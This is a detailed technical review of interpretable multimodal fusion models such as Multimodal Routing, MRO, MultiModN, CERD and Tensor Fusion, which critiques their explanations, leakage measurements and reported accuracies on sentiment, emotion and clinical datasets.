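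On CMU-MOSEI sentiment, the routed model almost matched MulT. On IEMOCAP, it was half a point better for anger but 3.4 points worse for happiness. Tsai and colleagues report one figure per model, without the spread across repeated training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

"Multimodal Routing" describes its version without routing as a generalised additive model, but four of that model's seven features come from pairs of modalities or from all three, so it isn't a sum of single-modality functions. The three points that routing adds on seven-class sentiment therefore come from the routing procedure and don't show that the task needs interactions between modalities. The benefit of routing is also uneven, since a single iteration did worse than no routing for three of the four emotions on IEMOCAP.

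For the six emotions in CMU-MOSEI, the routed model's accuracy was within about two points of MulT's. Every model scored 91.7 per cent on surprise. Tsai and colleagues explain that so few clips carry this label that the models never predicted it.

### Explanations of single clips

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the local explanations with six clips. In one, a man introduces the film *Sweeney Todd*, mentions that it is a musical and advises people who dislike musicals not to see it. He says "don't" and frowns at one point, but he gives no opinion of his own, and the correct label is neutral. The model assigns the combination of words and face a high value of *pr* for "neutral". Tsai and colleagues think this confirms their own reasoning that neither the words nor the frown alone would determine the label.

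In another clip, a woman describes a successful audition for a Broadway show. She talks about love, smiles broadly and sounds happy. The combination of text, sound and video receives a high value for "happy", and Tsai and colleagues again find this sensible because all three modalities seem to matter.

The first clip may involve an interaction between modalities, since the meaning of the frown may depend on what the speaker is saying. In the second, the words, voice and face all suggest happiness, so an additive model could recognise it by adding the three pieces of evidence, or possibly from the smile alone. A high weight on the combination of all three modalities therefore doesn't show that the prediction needed a combination.

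The plotted values also belong to each clip's correct label, which may not be the label the model predicted. For a clip the model got wrong, such a plot would explain the score of the correct label rather than the score of the predicted one.

### Averages over the dataset

For the global explanation, Tsai and colleagues publish a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average coefficient between every feature and every label. They compare it with 1/7, or 0.143, the value each sentiment label would receive if a feature were divided equally. The intervals for three of the features are:

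| Sentiment | Words | Voice | Words with voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (strongly negative) | 0.052–0.066 | 0.531–0.747 | 0.012–0.030 |
| −2 | 0.349–0.511 | 0.033–0.066 | 0.012–0.025 |
| −1 | 0.094–0.125 | 0.044–0.075 | 0.018–0.037 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.194–0.328 | 0.051–0.079 | 0.011–0.045 |
| +1 | 0.078–0.166 | 0.054–0.123 | 0.014–0.033 |
| +2 | 0.025–0.042 | 0.045–0.069 | 0.021–0.096 |
| +3 (strongly positive) | 0.017–0.039 | 0.025–0.040 | 0.728–0.904 |

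From these figures, Tsai and colleagues conclude that the model relies on voice for strongly negative predictions, on words combined with voice for strongly positive ones, and on words for neutral ones. The first two conclusions match the largest numbers in the table, but the third does not, because the largest coefficient for words is for −2, at 0.35 to 0.51, and their coefficient for neutral is second-largest.

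The claim about neutral sentiment makes sense if one compares features for the same label, since the words have a larger coefficient for neutral than any other feature. Multiplying by the activations weakens even this reading, because the words' average for neutral then lies between 0.128 and 0.206, which includes 0.143 and overlaps with the triple's range of 0.113 to 0.164. Tsai and colleagues themselves write in their supplementary material that many different features contribute to neutral and milder predictions.

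The intervals also seem too wide for the stated formula if the averages cover the whole dataset. The formula is the usual one for an average, so the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of clips. Coefficients lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5. An interval as wide as 0.531 to 0.747 would then require an average over no more than about 80 clips, but CMU-MOSEI has more than 23,000. Either the averages come from a small sample, or the intervals measure something other than the uncertainty in an average.

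The published activations are also inconsistent with the other averages. A feature's coefficients sum to one on every clip, so its average values of *pr*, added over all labels, must equal its average activation. For the face, these values add up to about 0.49, but the published average activation is 0.81 to 0.88, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same model and the same clips.

Tsai and colleagues also make a smaller mistake by comparing the emotion coefficients with 1/7. There are only six emotions, so an equal division would give 0.167. The range for the triple's link to sadness, 0.146 to 0.197, includes that value, so the link does not stand out from an equal division.

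### Which label, not which feature

The softmax in the routing adjustment runs over the labels, so each feature's coefficients sum to one however important the feature is. The coefficients therefore show how a feature is divided among the labels, but not how important it is compared with other features. In the worked example, both features' coefficients sum to one, and would still do so if the pair's activation were 0.01.

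MulT's attention maps have the same limitation. The activations in Multimodal Routing could in principle supply the missing ranking, but their averages are mostly so close to the maximum that they show little about which features matter most. Tsai and colleagues report averages above 0.8 for every feature except the pair of words and face, and above 0.9 for five of the seven.

Dividing each feature among the labels also makes the labels compete, which does not suit emotions. If a trembling voice is evidence of both fear and sadness, the voice feature has to split its coefficients between them. If a clip expresses no emotion, the model still has to distribute every feature fully over six emotions.

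On CMU-MOSEI sentiment, five of the seven features each have their largest average coefficient for a different label. These are the three features in the table, the pair of voice and face, which goes mainly to −1, and the triple, whose largest coefficient is for +2. This division of labels among features may have arisen by chance in training and then been reinforced by routing. Each combination may instead reveal a different degree of sentiment, but then it would be odd for words with voice to be so closely tied to strong praise and hardly at all to strong criticism. Retraining the model from several random starts would help to distinguish the two explanations.

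Later work on a related design gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trained two versions of a network on text, speech and motion-capture data from IEMOCAP. In each version, a router divides its weight among seven small networks, called experts, and combines their outputs. One router concentrated its weight on one or two experts and gave none to several others, while the other spread its weight more evenly. The more even distribution did not improve accuracy, so accuracy gives no reason to treat either pattern as the right one for the task.

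### The missing sign and size

The contribution of feature *i* to label *j* is pᵢ rᵢⱼ oⱼ · (fᵢWᵢⱼ). Tsai and colleagues plot only pᵢrᵢⱼ. Both factors are positive, so the plot cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. It also omits the dot product, which determines much of the contribution's size.

In the worked example after one iteration, *pr* is 0.75 for the link from words to "sincere" and 0.78 for the link from the pair to "sarcastic", so a plot of *pr* would colour the two links almost identically. But the words add 1.50 to the "sincere" logit, and the pair adds 2.34 to the "sarcastic" logit. If the output weight for "sincere" were −1 instead of 1, the words would lower that logit by 1.50, and *pr* would still be 0.75.

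A feature can receive a high coefficient because it counts against a label. The coefficient depends on the feature's agreement with the concept *cⱼ*, but the sign of the contribution depends on the feature's agreement with the output vector *oⱼ*. When the label's logit is negative, the concept points away from *oⱼ*, so a feature that agrees strongly with the concept can make a negative contribution. Tsai and colleagues instead expect a high coefficient to accompany a large positive contribution, because all three factors require similarity between the feature and the concept.

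This problem occurs in practice with the label "surprise". The model never predicts surprise, so with the usual cut-off, the seven contributions together give it a negative logit on every clip. Tsai and colleagues nevertheless report a strong link between surprise and the pair of words and voice, with an average coefficient between 0.46 and 0.62.

Fear looks like a similar case. The model scores 90.5 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 86.0, the same as a model that never predicted fear, if F1 is weighted by the number of clips with and without the label. Tsai and colleagues link the words to fear, with a coefficient of 0.38 to 0.58. Two of their four main findings about emotions therefore appear to concern labels that the model never predicts.

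The same doubt applies to strongly positive sentiment. The average of 0.73 to 0.90 for words with voice covers all clips. CMU-MOSEI leans only slightly towards positive opinions, so this feature must send most of its weight to "strongly positive" even on many clips that are not strongly positive. On those clips, a high coefficient can hardly mean that the feature is evidence of strong praise.

These omissions are easy to fix. The model already computes the complete term for every feature and label, and plotting it would show both its sign and its size. For sentiment, users would also need to compare a feature's terms across labels, because adding the same amount to all seven logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

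### Mixed contents

Even the complete terms would mix unimodal contributions with interactions. The encoder for words and voice takes both modalities as input, and its training objective doesn't require it to exclude what either would reveal alone. MulT's crossmodal layers also add the target modality's own information back in at every step. A paired feature can therefore consist largely of information about the words, and the three-modality feature can contain anything the smaller features contain. Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022) later measured this leakage in *Beyond Additive Fusion*. In *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024) found that routing also gave too much weight to the three-modality feature on exclusive-or data that needed only one pair.

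Information also moves from combinations into the single-modality terms, because the words' coefficient depends on the concepts, which every feature helps to build. Suppose the compliment in the worked example is spoken in a warm voice, and the pair's converted values change from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1. After one iteration, the words' coefficient for "sincere" is 0.97 instead of 0.75, and their contribution to that logit is 1.94 instead of 1.50. The words and their encoder's output are the same as before, so the term labelled "words" changed only because the voice did, which means it contains an interaction.

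The final formula is still a sum of seven terms. But in the notation of the eight-part split, the text term is not a function *g₁*(*t*) of the text alone, and the paired terms are not the purified *h* terms.

### Evidence from examples and from masking

Tsai and colleagues support their explanations with the six clips and earlier psychology research. They cite studies of emotional vocalisations for the link between voice and negative sentiment, and studies of emotional speech for their finding that anger is linked to the voice and face together. Such agreement makes the explanations plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but not necessarily faithful.

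One could test faithfulness directly by setting a single activation to zero and checking whether the prediction changes as the weights imply. Tsai and colleagues did not publish such a test. Their results with simplified versions of the model show that the routing procedure improves accuracy, but not whether its coefficients explain a prediction.

A clinical successor to the model does include an intervention. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026) used hourly measurements, doctors' notes and chest X-rays from intensive-care patients to identify 25 medical conditions. Their model has ten components, called routes: three for single modalities, six for pairs and one for all three together. Each pair has two routes because the model treats, for example, "X-rays updated with notes" and "notes updated with X-rays"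 as different.

Hooman and colleagues also changed the softmax so that the coefficients for each label sum to one over the routes, so routes for the same condition can be compared directly. But the displayed weight is still the product of an activation and a coefficient, and leaves out the vector that the route carries.

The researchers tested the weights by masking a modality in the trained model, which switches off every route that involves it and divides the weight of those routes among the remaining ones. For several groups of conditions, the results broadly matched the weights. For instance, X-rays had a relatively large weight for respiratory diseases, and the average F1 for those diseases fell from 0.40 to 0.31 when X-rays were masked.

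Stroke and related diseases of the brain's blood vessels were the most revealing exception. The route for X-rays updated with notes received 40 per cent of the weight, but removing the X-rays lowered F1 only from 0.61 to 0.60, while removing the notes lowered it to 0.12. Hooman and colleagues conclude that the notes were the main source and that the model may have relied on a shortcut, such as particular keywords. Although the route's weight suggests that the model combined the two sources, the route apparently carried information that was available from the notes alone.

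Masking is not a perfect test either, because the network was trained only on complete records, never with six of its ten routes switched off. When Hooman and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, the masked model had an AUC of 0.76 with measurements alone and 0.74 with measurements and notes, compared with 0.80 for the complete model. Adding notes is unlikely to make the prediction harder, so some of the loss under masking probably comes from disrupting the network rather than from the missing information.

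## Multimodal Residual Optimization: learning interactions from what single modalities miss

Wörtwein and colleagues designed Multimodal Residual Optimization (MRO) to prevent the kind of leakage that affects Multimodal Routing. In MRO, the parts of the model that read several modalities learn to correct the errors, or residuals, left by the parts that read fewer.

The idea follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If the words alone account for a label, the model should attribute it to the words and not to the combination of words and face.

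### Seven networks and three losses

An MRO model for text, sound and video consists of seven small neural networks. Three of them read one modality each, three read a pair, and one reads all three modalities. The prediction is the sum of their outputs:

ŷ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + ŷ₃

Here ŷ₁ is the summed output of the three single-modality networks, ŷ₂ is the summed output of the three pair networks, and ŷ₃ is the output of the network that takes all three modalities as input.

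This structure guarantees that ŷ₁ contains no interactions and that ŷ₂ contains no trimodal ones. But a network that takes words and face as input can still predict from the words alone. If researchers train all seven networks jointly to reduce the error of the final sum, that error is the same whichever network learns the effect of the words.

MRO therefore uses three losses, one for each level:

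loss = L(y, ŷ₁) + L(y, sg(ŷ₁) + ŷ₂) + L(y, sg(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂) + ŷ₃)

L measures the gap between the label *y* and a prediction. Wörtwein and colleagues use absolute error for ratings and cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, for categories. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which leaves a number unchanged but means it is treated as a constant during training. The second loss therefore adjusts only the pair networks, and the third adjusts only the network for all three modalities.

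### One training example

In one clip from IEMOCAP, a person says "Oh, my God. That's so dramatic" with a smile and a slight laugh. Wörtwein and colleagues asked people to rate its valence, meaning how pleasant the expressed emotion is, on a scale standardised so that zero is average. Those who read only the transcript rated it −0.70, those who heard only the muffled voice rated it −0.12, and those who saw only the muted video rated it 1.70. The rating for the complete clip was 1.68.

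Take 1.68 as the label, and suppose that the networks give these outputs at some point in training:

| Level | Output | Running total | Error | Networks that this error adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single modalities | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.94 | The three single-modality networks |
| Pairs | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.44 | The three pair networks |
| All three | 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.34 | The three-modality network |

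All three totals are too low, so training raises the outputs at every level. Joint training would use only the last error, 0.34, and would push all seven outputs up equally. The three-modality network could then learn the effect of the smile as easily as the face network.

The stop-gradient matters when the running totals err in opposite directions. Suppose the pair networks later reach 1.10 while the other outputs stay the same. The running totals are then 0.74, 1.84 and 1.94, so the first is too low and the other two are too high. Without the stop-gradient, the first loss would push the single-modality networks up and the other two would push them down. An absolute error pushes equally hard whatever its size, so the two downward pushes would outweigh the upward one. The single-modality networks would move away from the label to offset the pair networks' error. With the stop-gradient, they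 keep moving up, and only the networks for combinations come down.

The single-modality networks could not reach 1.68 on this clip without making their predictions worse for other clips, such as those with the same smile but different words. Training on many examples leads them to the sum that best fits the whole dataset. Wörtwein and colleagues fitted such a sum to people's ratings of the separate modalities, and it gave 0.74 for this clip. This weighted sum leaves 0.94 unexplained, which the pair networks may be able to learn.

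Removing the stop-gradient made the separation worse, although Wörtwein and colleagues note that the best solution is theoretically the same with or without it. On CMU-MOSEI, leakage for polarity (the strength of a sentiment regardless of its direction) rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.19 standard deviations.

### Training one level at a time

Sequential MRO, or sMRO, trains the single-modality networks until they stop improving and then freezes them. It next trains the pair networks to correct the remaining error, freezes those too, and finally trains the three-modality network.

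The procedure resembles gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from a series of small models, each fitted to the gradient of the previous error. Boosting with three models would work badly here because the gradient of an absolute error is always 1 or −1. sMRO instead minimises the error of the running total directly.

The absolute error still has a drawback for separating interactions, as the toy sarcasm detector shows. The detector outputs 1 in only one of its four cases. With squared error, the best additive prediction is unique and leaves exactly the pair term of ±0.25 that the functional ANOVA gives. With absolute error, this additive prediction is off by 0.25 on average, and so is a constant prediction of zero. The single-modality networks could therefore output zero everywhere and leave the whole score to the pair network without increasing the error. Experiments would be needed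 to tell whether this happens in practice.

### Formulas for three modalities

To measure leakage, Wörtwein and colleagues extended the calculation behind EMAP, which separates only additive from non-additive parts. Write f̄(t) for a model's average output when the text *t* stays fixed and the sound and video vary over the whole dataset. Write f̄(t, a) for the average when only the video varies, and f̄ for the overall average. The unimodal contributions (UC), bimodal interactions (BI) and trimodal interaction (TI) are then

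UC = f̄(t) + f̄(a) + f̄(v) − 2f̄
BI = f̄(t, a) + f̄(t, v) + f̄(a, v) − 2[f̄(t) + f̄(a) + f̄(v)] + 3f̄
TI = f(t, a, v) − UC − BI

The three averages at the start of BI contain every unimodal contribution twice, so the formula subtracts each one twice. The last term then corrects the constant. In the eight-part split, UC is the constant plus the three *g* terms, BI is the sum of the three *h* terms, and TI is *k*.

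Suppose a model outputs 1 when three independent fair bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), each average with one bit fixed is 1/4, each average with two bits fixed is 1/2, and the overall average is 1/8. This gives

UC = 3/4 − 2/8 = 0.5
BI = 3/2 − 2 × 3/4 + 3/8 = 0.375
TI = 1 − 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125

Only an eighth of the score is a trimodal interaction, even though the model needs all three bits to output 1.

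The leakage measure applies these formulas to the model's own components:

leakage = |UC(ŷ₂ + ŷ₃)| + |BI(ŷ₃)|

The first part is the unimodal information in the components for combinations, and the second is the bimodal information in the component for all three modalities. Wörtwein and colleagues average the result over the test clips and divide it by the standard deviation of the training labels. A score of 0 means perfect separation, and a score of 1 means the misplaced information is as large as one standard deviation of the labels.

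Like EMAP, the measure needs the full grid of real and mismatched inputs, so it is too slow to use in the training loss. MRO learns only from real clips, and its best split can differ from the one in the formulas when modalities are correlated.

### How much leaks

Wörtwein and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial datasets with known answers. In one, the label was the sum of three inputs and required no interactions. In the other, it was the sum of the inputs' three pairwise products and required only bimodal interactions. Joint training and Multimodal Routing both leaked heavily, while MRO and sMRO leaked almost nothing.

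Measurements during training show that MRO removes leakage gradually. Leakage increased in the first passes through the data because the single-modality networks had not yet learned much and the networks for combinations compensated. After a few more passes, the single-modality networks caught up and leakage fell to zero.

Stopping early can therefore leave some leakage behind. Researchers often stop training when performance on held-out data no longer improves. Even with such early stopping, MRO and sMRO leaked significantly less on real data than joint training and routing did. Without it, Wörtwein and colleagues obtained these ranges:

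| Task | Joint training | sMRO | MRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI: sentiment | 0.14–0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMU-MOSEI: sentiment | 0.41–0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMU-MOSEI: polarity | 0.44–0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CMU-MOSEI: happiness | 0.44–0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| IEMOCAP: arousal | 0.41–0.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| IEMOCAP: valence | 0.20–0.21 | 0.00 | 0.05–0.06 |
| SEWA: arousal | 0.81–0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
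| SEWA: valence | 0.29–0.31 | 0.00 | 0.02–0.03 |
| TPOT: type of emotion | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Instagram: purpose of the post | 0.12–0.13 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02 |

Arousal is how excited or calm a person seems. SEWA is a German dataset, and TPOT comes from a study of parents and teenagers. The Instagram posts have only two modalities, an image and a caption.

Joint training uses the same seven networks as MRO, so the difference comes from the loss. The difference remained when Wörtwein and colleagues replaced these simple networks with transformers. For sentiment on CMU-MOSEI, leakage was 0.64 to 0.67 with joint training and 0.01 with MRO.

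Wörtwein and colleagues trained the models in the table for longer than is best for accuracy, and expected them to generalise less well as a result. The figures show how clean the separation can become, but the accuracy results that follow come from different models.

### Accuracy on six datasets

The performance comparison included Multimodal Routing, joint training and a single network that took all three modalities as input, but not MulT. Higher scores are better in every row. CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI are scored by correlation with the labels, and IEMOCAP and SEWA by concordance correlation, which also penalises predictions on the wrong scale. TPOT is scored by accuracy and Instagram by AUC.

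| Task | Single trimodal network | Routing | Joint training | sMRO | MRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI: sentiment | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| CMU-MOSEI: sentiment | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.727 |
| CMU-MOSEI: polarity | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.593 | 0.605 |
| CMU-MOSEI: happiness | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.630 | 0.641 |
| IEMOCAP: arousal | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.611 |
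| IEMOCAP: valence | 0.647 | 0.655 | 0.624 | 0.603 | 0.634 |
| SEWA: arousal | 0.317 | 0.263 | 0.293 | 0.292 | 0.304 |
| SEWA: valence | 0.268 | 0.335 | 0.268 | 0.310 | 0.337 |
| TPOT: type of emotion | 0.565 | 0.554 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.574 |
| Instagram: purpose of the post | 0.876 | 0.731 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Published mean | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.599 |

MRO had the highest mean and was never significantly worse than another model. It was significantly better than joint training on two tasks, happiness on CMU-MOSEI and valence on SEWA. The published mean for routing, 0.595, is wrong, because its ten scores average 0.578. Most of the gap between routing and MRO comes from the Instagram posts. On the other nine tasks, routing averages 0.560 and MRO 0.566.

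The separation therefore does not measurably reduce accuracy compared with these baselines. It also adds little training time. On CMU-MOSI, training took 33 seconds with MRO, 30 with joint training and 68 with routing.

But the baselines are modest. Wörtwein and colleagues summarised each clip's facial and acoustic measurements as averages and similar statistics, so no model in the table could detect an interaction that depends on timing, such as a frown accompanying a particular word. MulT's crossmodal attention is designed to find such connections.

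Removing ŷ₂ and ŷ₃ from the trained MRO models lowered the mean score from 0.599 to 0.587. This is a fairer test than masking parts of a routing model, because the first loss trains ŷ₁ to predict the label on its own. The remaining additive model performs about as well as the single trimodal network, which scored 0.588. Wörtwein and colleagues conclude that interactions are necessary for the best performance, but the gain is only 0.012 on a mean that mixes four kinds of score, which fits Hessel and Lee's results with EMAP.

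### Comparison with human judgement

A clean separation does not show that the model learned the right interactions, so Wörtwein and colleagues compared the size of the interaction parts with human judgements on three datasets.

Annotators had marked how informative the words, voice and face were in each TPOT clip. Wörtwein and colleagues removed ŷ₂ and ŷ₃ and added up the absolute changes in the four class probabilities. The total averaged 0.299 for clips with at least two informative modalities and 0.264 for clips with only one. These totals mean that about 15 and 13 percentage points of probability moved between classes.

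The difference is statistically reliable (p < 0.001) but small, and it does not necessarily come from better use of interactions, because the separate contributions of two informative modalities may add up. The same change in a model's scores also changes the probabilities more when its prediction is uncertain, so clips with two informative modalities could show larger changes because they were harder to classify.

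Annotators had labeled the Instagram posts by how the meanings of image and caption relate. The meanings are parallel if both convey the same thing, amplifying if together they strengthen or weaken the message, and divergent if they conflict. The interaction part changed the probabilities most for amplifying posts, by 0.317, compared with 0.272 for parallel and 0.256 for divergent posts. Amplifying posts differed significantly from each of the other two groups.

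Conflicting posts needed interactions least, though one might expect them to need interactions most. Wörtwein and colleagues explain that the label "divergent" means only that the meanings conflict and doesn't specify how people combine them. If a positive caption and a negative image cancel out to a neutral message, adding their separate effects is enough. The explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after the result and could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

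The third comparison required a new study of 100 clips from IEMOCAP, ten for each of its ten speakers. Forty crowd workers rated each of two dimensions, arousal and valence. Each worker saw 20 clips in four versions:

- the transcript alone
- the muted video alone
- the voice alone, filtered to remove frequencies above 660 hertz so that the words were unintelligible
- the complete clip with its transcript and original sound

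Workers rated the single modalities first and the complete clips last, so that knowing the full clip could not influence the earlier ratings. Eight people rated each version of each clip.

Wörtwein and colleagues then predicted the ratings of the complete clips with a weighted sum of the three single-modality ratings. The sum explained 85 per cent of the variance for both arousal and valence, so people's judgements of these clips were mostly additive. Some of the clips with the largest errors had words that strengthened an emotion without showing its direction, as in "That's so dramatic". In others, the words were ambiguous, or a modality that usually matters little contained something striking. In one clip, the speaker says "I did exactly what they told me to do" in a loud, determined voice. The weighted sum predicted a valence of −0.06, but people who saw the whole clip rated it −1.06.

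If MRO learns the interactions that people use, its interaction part should be larger on clips where the weighted sum fails. For valence, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.202 (p = 0.043), so one accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in the other. The correlation for arousal was not significant, which Wörtwein and colleagues suggest may be due to noisier training.

This is weak support. With two dimensions tested, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.025, which the valence result would not meet. The comparison also uses absolute sizes, so an interaction part that pushed a prediction in the wrong direction would count as agreement. People heard the original sound only in the complete clip, so part of what the weighted sum missed may be information above 660 hertz rather than an interaction. The model's code repository, *MultimodalResidualOptimization*,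 includes the averaged ratings, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, although the IEMOCAP features require a data-sharing agreement.

### Shared information and SMURF

MRO separates interactions from unimodal contributions, but it has no rule for assigning information that several modalities share. The first loss depends only on the sum of the unimodal networks' outputs, so if cheerful words and a smile both indicate happiness, training can credit either one.

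Wörtwein, Allen, Cohn and Morency, four of the five researchers behind MRO, turned to shared information in 2024 with SMURF. The full name is "Statistical Modality Uniqueness and Redundancy Factorization", according to dblp's *26th ICMI 2024* (2024), a bibliography of that year's conference on multimodal interaction. The name refers to separating unique from redundant information, whereas MRO separates components by how many modalities they need.

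### MultiModN: one modality after another

*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) divides a prediction into steps, one for each modality. The model keeps a state, which is a list of numbers with learned starting values. Each modality's encoder takes the current state and that modality's data and outputs an updated state for the next encoder. A decoder can turn any of these states into a prediction, and the training loss averages the errors measured after each step. If a modality is missing, the model skips its encoder.

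Users can watch the prediction change as each modality is added. The initial prediction plus all the changes equals the final prediction exactly, but the size of each change depends on the order. Suppose the initial probability of sarcasm is 0.5, and words and voice contain the same evidence, which raises it to 0.8. Whichever comes first gets credit for the whole 0.3 increase, and the other gets none. With an exclusive-or, the first modality changes nothing and the second gets credit for the entire interaction.

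Swamy and colleagues used one fixed order in their experiments. They point out that training with random orders could make the model independent of order. The final prediction would then be the same for every order, but the changes along the way would still differ.

They also score each encoder's importance by running it alone from the initial state and measuring how far the prediction moves. This score doesn't depend on the order in which the encoders run, but it leaves out interactions. If the prediction depended on the exclusive-or of two inputs, both would score zero.

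Swamy and colleagues tested MultiModN on ten tasks with hospital, education and weather data. None of the tasks involved speakers' words, voices and faces. On all ten, MultiModN matched a model that joined the same features in parallel. In 20 comparisons with a multimodal transformer, covering single-task and multi-task models, MultiModN was significantly better in seven and slightly worse in two. The confidence intervals overlapped in the other eleven.

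MultiModN's main advantage appeared when data were missing in a misleading pattern. Swamy and colleagues removed one modality from up to 80 per cent of the training records in one diagnostic class, then reversed the pattern in the test data. The parallel model had learned to use the missing data to predict the class, and its AUC fell to 0.385, worse than guessing. MultiModN's AUC fell by only about 10 per cent.

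### CERD: measured and reconstructed inputs

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, fill in missing modalities but keep track of which inputs are real. Their model classifies Alzheimer's disease and the severity of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from four types of data, such as brain scans and genetics. It works as follows:

1. For each missing modality, a generator reconstructs a representation from the patient's other data.
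2. The model adds one learned vector to every observed representation and a different one to every generated representation, which marks where each came from.
3. A transformer layer lets the modalities exchange information, and a set of expert networks processes the result.
4. Eleven branches each predict the probabilities of the classes. Four branches read one modality's features, six read a pair, and one reads all four.
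5. The model averages these predictions with weights *w* that sum to one: p = Σ w_b p_b.

A branch's weight depends on a learned preference, on how strongly the branch favors one class, and on the reliability of its inputs. Observed modalities have a reliability of 1, and the model predicts a reliability between 0 and 1 for each generated modality. To explain a prediction, Wan and colleagues divide each branch's share of the final probability equally among the modalities it uses.

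The shares add up exactly, but they do not separate the modalities. The single-modality branches use features from after step 3, which already contain information from the other modalities. The training loss also rewards every branch for predicting the full label, so a pair branch can lower the loss by repeating what one modality shows alone. MRO instead trains the pair networks only on the error left by the single-modality networks.

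Equal division can also credit a modality that the branch ignores. If the branch for all four modalities has a weight of 0.4 and gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.36 to the final probability. Each modality is credited with 0.09, even if the branch uses only three of them.

CERD had the highest average accuracy among seven models on both datasets, with 65.7 per cent for Alzheimer's disease and 63.2 per cent for ADHD, compared with 64.8 and 62.8 per cent for the closest competitors. On the Alzheimer's test set of 318 people, that lead amounts to about three more correct predictions, and several models' results varied by one to five percentage points between runs. Keeping only the branch for all four modalities lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 2.2 points, so the additional branches at least did not make predictions worse.

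Wan and colleagues checked the explanations against Shapley values from two separately trained classifiers. Shapley values are a standard way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. All three methods ranked brain scans first for Alzheimer's disease and behaviour and environment first for ADHD. This agreement shows that these modalities are informative in the data, but the Shapley values measure what the other two classifiers rely on, so they are not evidence of what CERD relies on.

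In a second check, Wan and colleagues hid one modality at a time and let CERD reconstruct it. Every modality's share fell, with genetics dropping from 27.5 to 16.8 per cent in the Alzheimer's predictions, for example. They take this to confirm that the model relies less on generated data, but much of the drop may follow from the weighting formula, which never gives a generated modality a higher reliability than an observed one.

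## Interpretable Tensor Fusion: relevance scores for products of modalities

MRO limits leakage by training the networks for combinations only on the errors that the single-modality networks leave. Interpretable Tensor Fusion (InTense), a 2024 model by Varshneya and colleagues, limits it through normalisation. InTense multiplies the modalities' vectors together and rescales the products so that they don't repeat what a single modality contributes. It then computes a relevance score for every modality and every product. InTense builds on the Tensor Fusion Network, an opaque model from 2017.

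### The Tensor Fusion Network

The remark "This movie is sick" can be praise or criticism. *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Zadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses it to illustrate interactions between modalities. A smile makes the remark positive and a frown makes it negative. A loud voice alone leaves it ambiguous, but a loud voice with a smile makes it strongly positive.

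In their network, encoders turn the words into 128 numbers and the voice and face into 32 numbers each. The network appends a constant 1 to each of these vectors and takes the outer product of all three. If each modality had only one number, the result would have eight entries:

(t, 1) ⊗ (a, 1) ⊗ (v, 1) → tav, ta, tv, av, t, a, v, 1

An entry that uses the 1 appended to a modality's vector leaves that modality out, so the tensor contains single terms and pairs as well as the triple product *tav*. Without the appended 1s, it would contain only *tav* terms.

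The full tensor has 129 × 33 × 33 = 140,481 entries. Of these, 192 are single-modality values, 9,216 are products of two modalities, 131,072 are products of three, and one is the constant. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HRIL* that the computation this design requires grows exponentially with the number of modalities. Adding a fourth modality with 32 numbers would increase the tensor to about 4.6 million entries.

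Zadeh and colleagues trained versions of the network on different parts of the tensor to find out which parts matter. On CMU-MOSI, they obtained these accuracies for positive versus negative sentiment:

| Input to the final layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Words only | 74.8 |
| Triple products only | 74.5 |
| Pair products only | 75.2 |
| Single entries and pair products | 75.3 |
| Three vectors joined, no products | 75.2 |
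| Full tensor | 77.1 |

Removing the triple products lowered the score by 1.8 points, and Zadeh and colleagues take this as confirmation that trimodal interactions are important. But the triple products alone did almost exactly as well as the words alone, which suggests that they contain much of the words' information. The voice and face vectors come from ReLU units, which output only zero or positive numbers. These numbers have a positive average, so multiplying the word vector by them preserves some of the words' information.

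The network's weights do not show how much each part contributes either, because two layers of 128 ReLU units follow the tensor and mix all its entries. A unit that adds *t* and *v* and responds only above a threshold can react to their combination, even though each input is a single term.

Replacing these layers with a simple weighted sum would not be enough to make the weights meaningful. Lengerich and colleagues give the example of a function with equal weights on two inputs and their product, which one can rewrite as a product of shifted inputs:

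t + v + tv = (t + 1)(v + 1) − 1

On the left, all three terms have a weight of 1. On the right, only the product and a constant remain. In ordinary statistics an analyst chooses whether to shift the inputs, but the encoders in a neural network learn the features and can learn such a shift during training. A large weight on a product therefore does not show that the modalities interact.

### Relevance scores from blocks of weights

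InTense has a single linear layer after the products. Its output is

b + Σ_I w_I · f_I

where *f_I* is the vector for a modality or a product of modalities *I*, *w_I* is the list of weights for that vector, and *b* is a constant. Each list of weights forms a block. The encoders read one modality each and do not exchange information, so the text term depends only on the text, unlike in Multimodal Routing.

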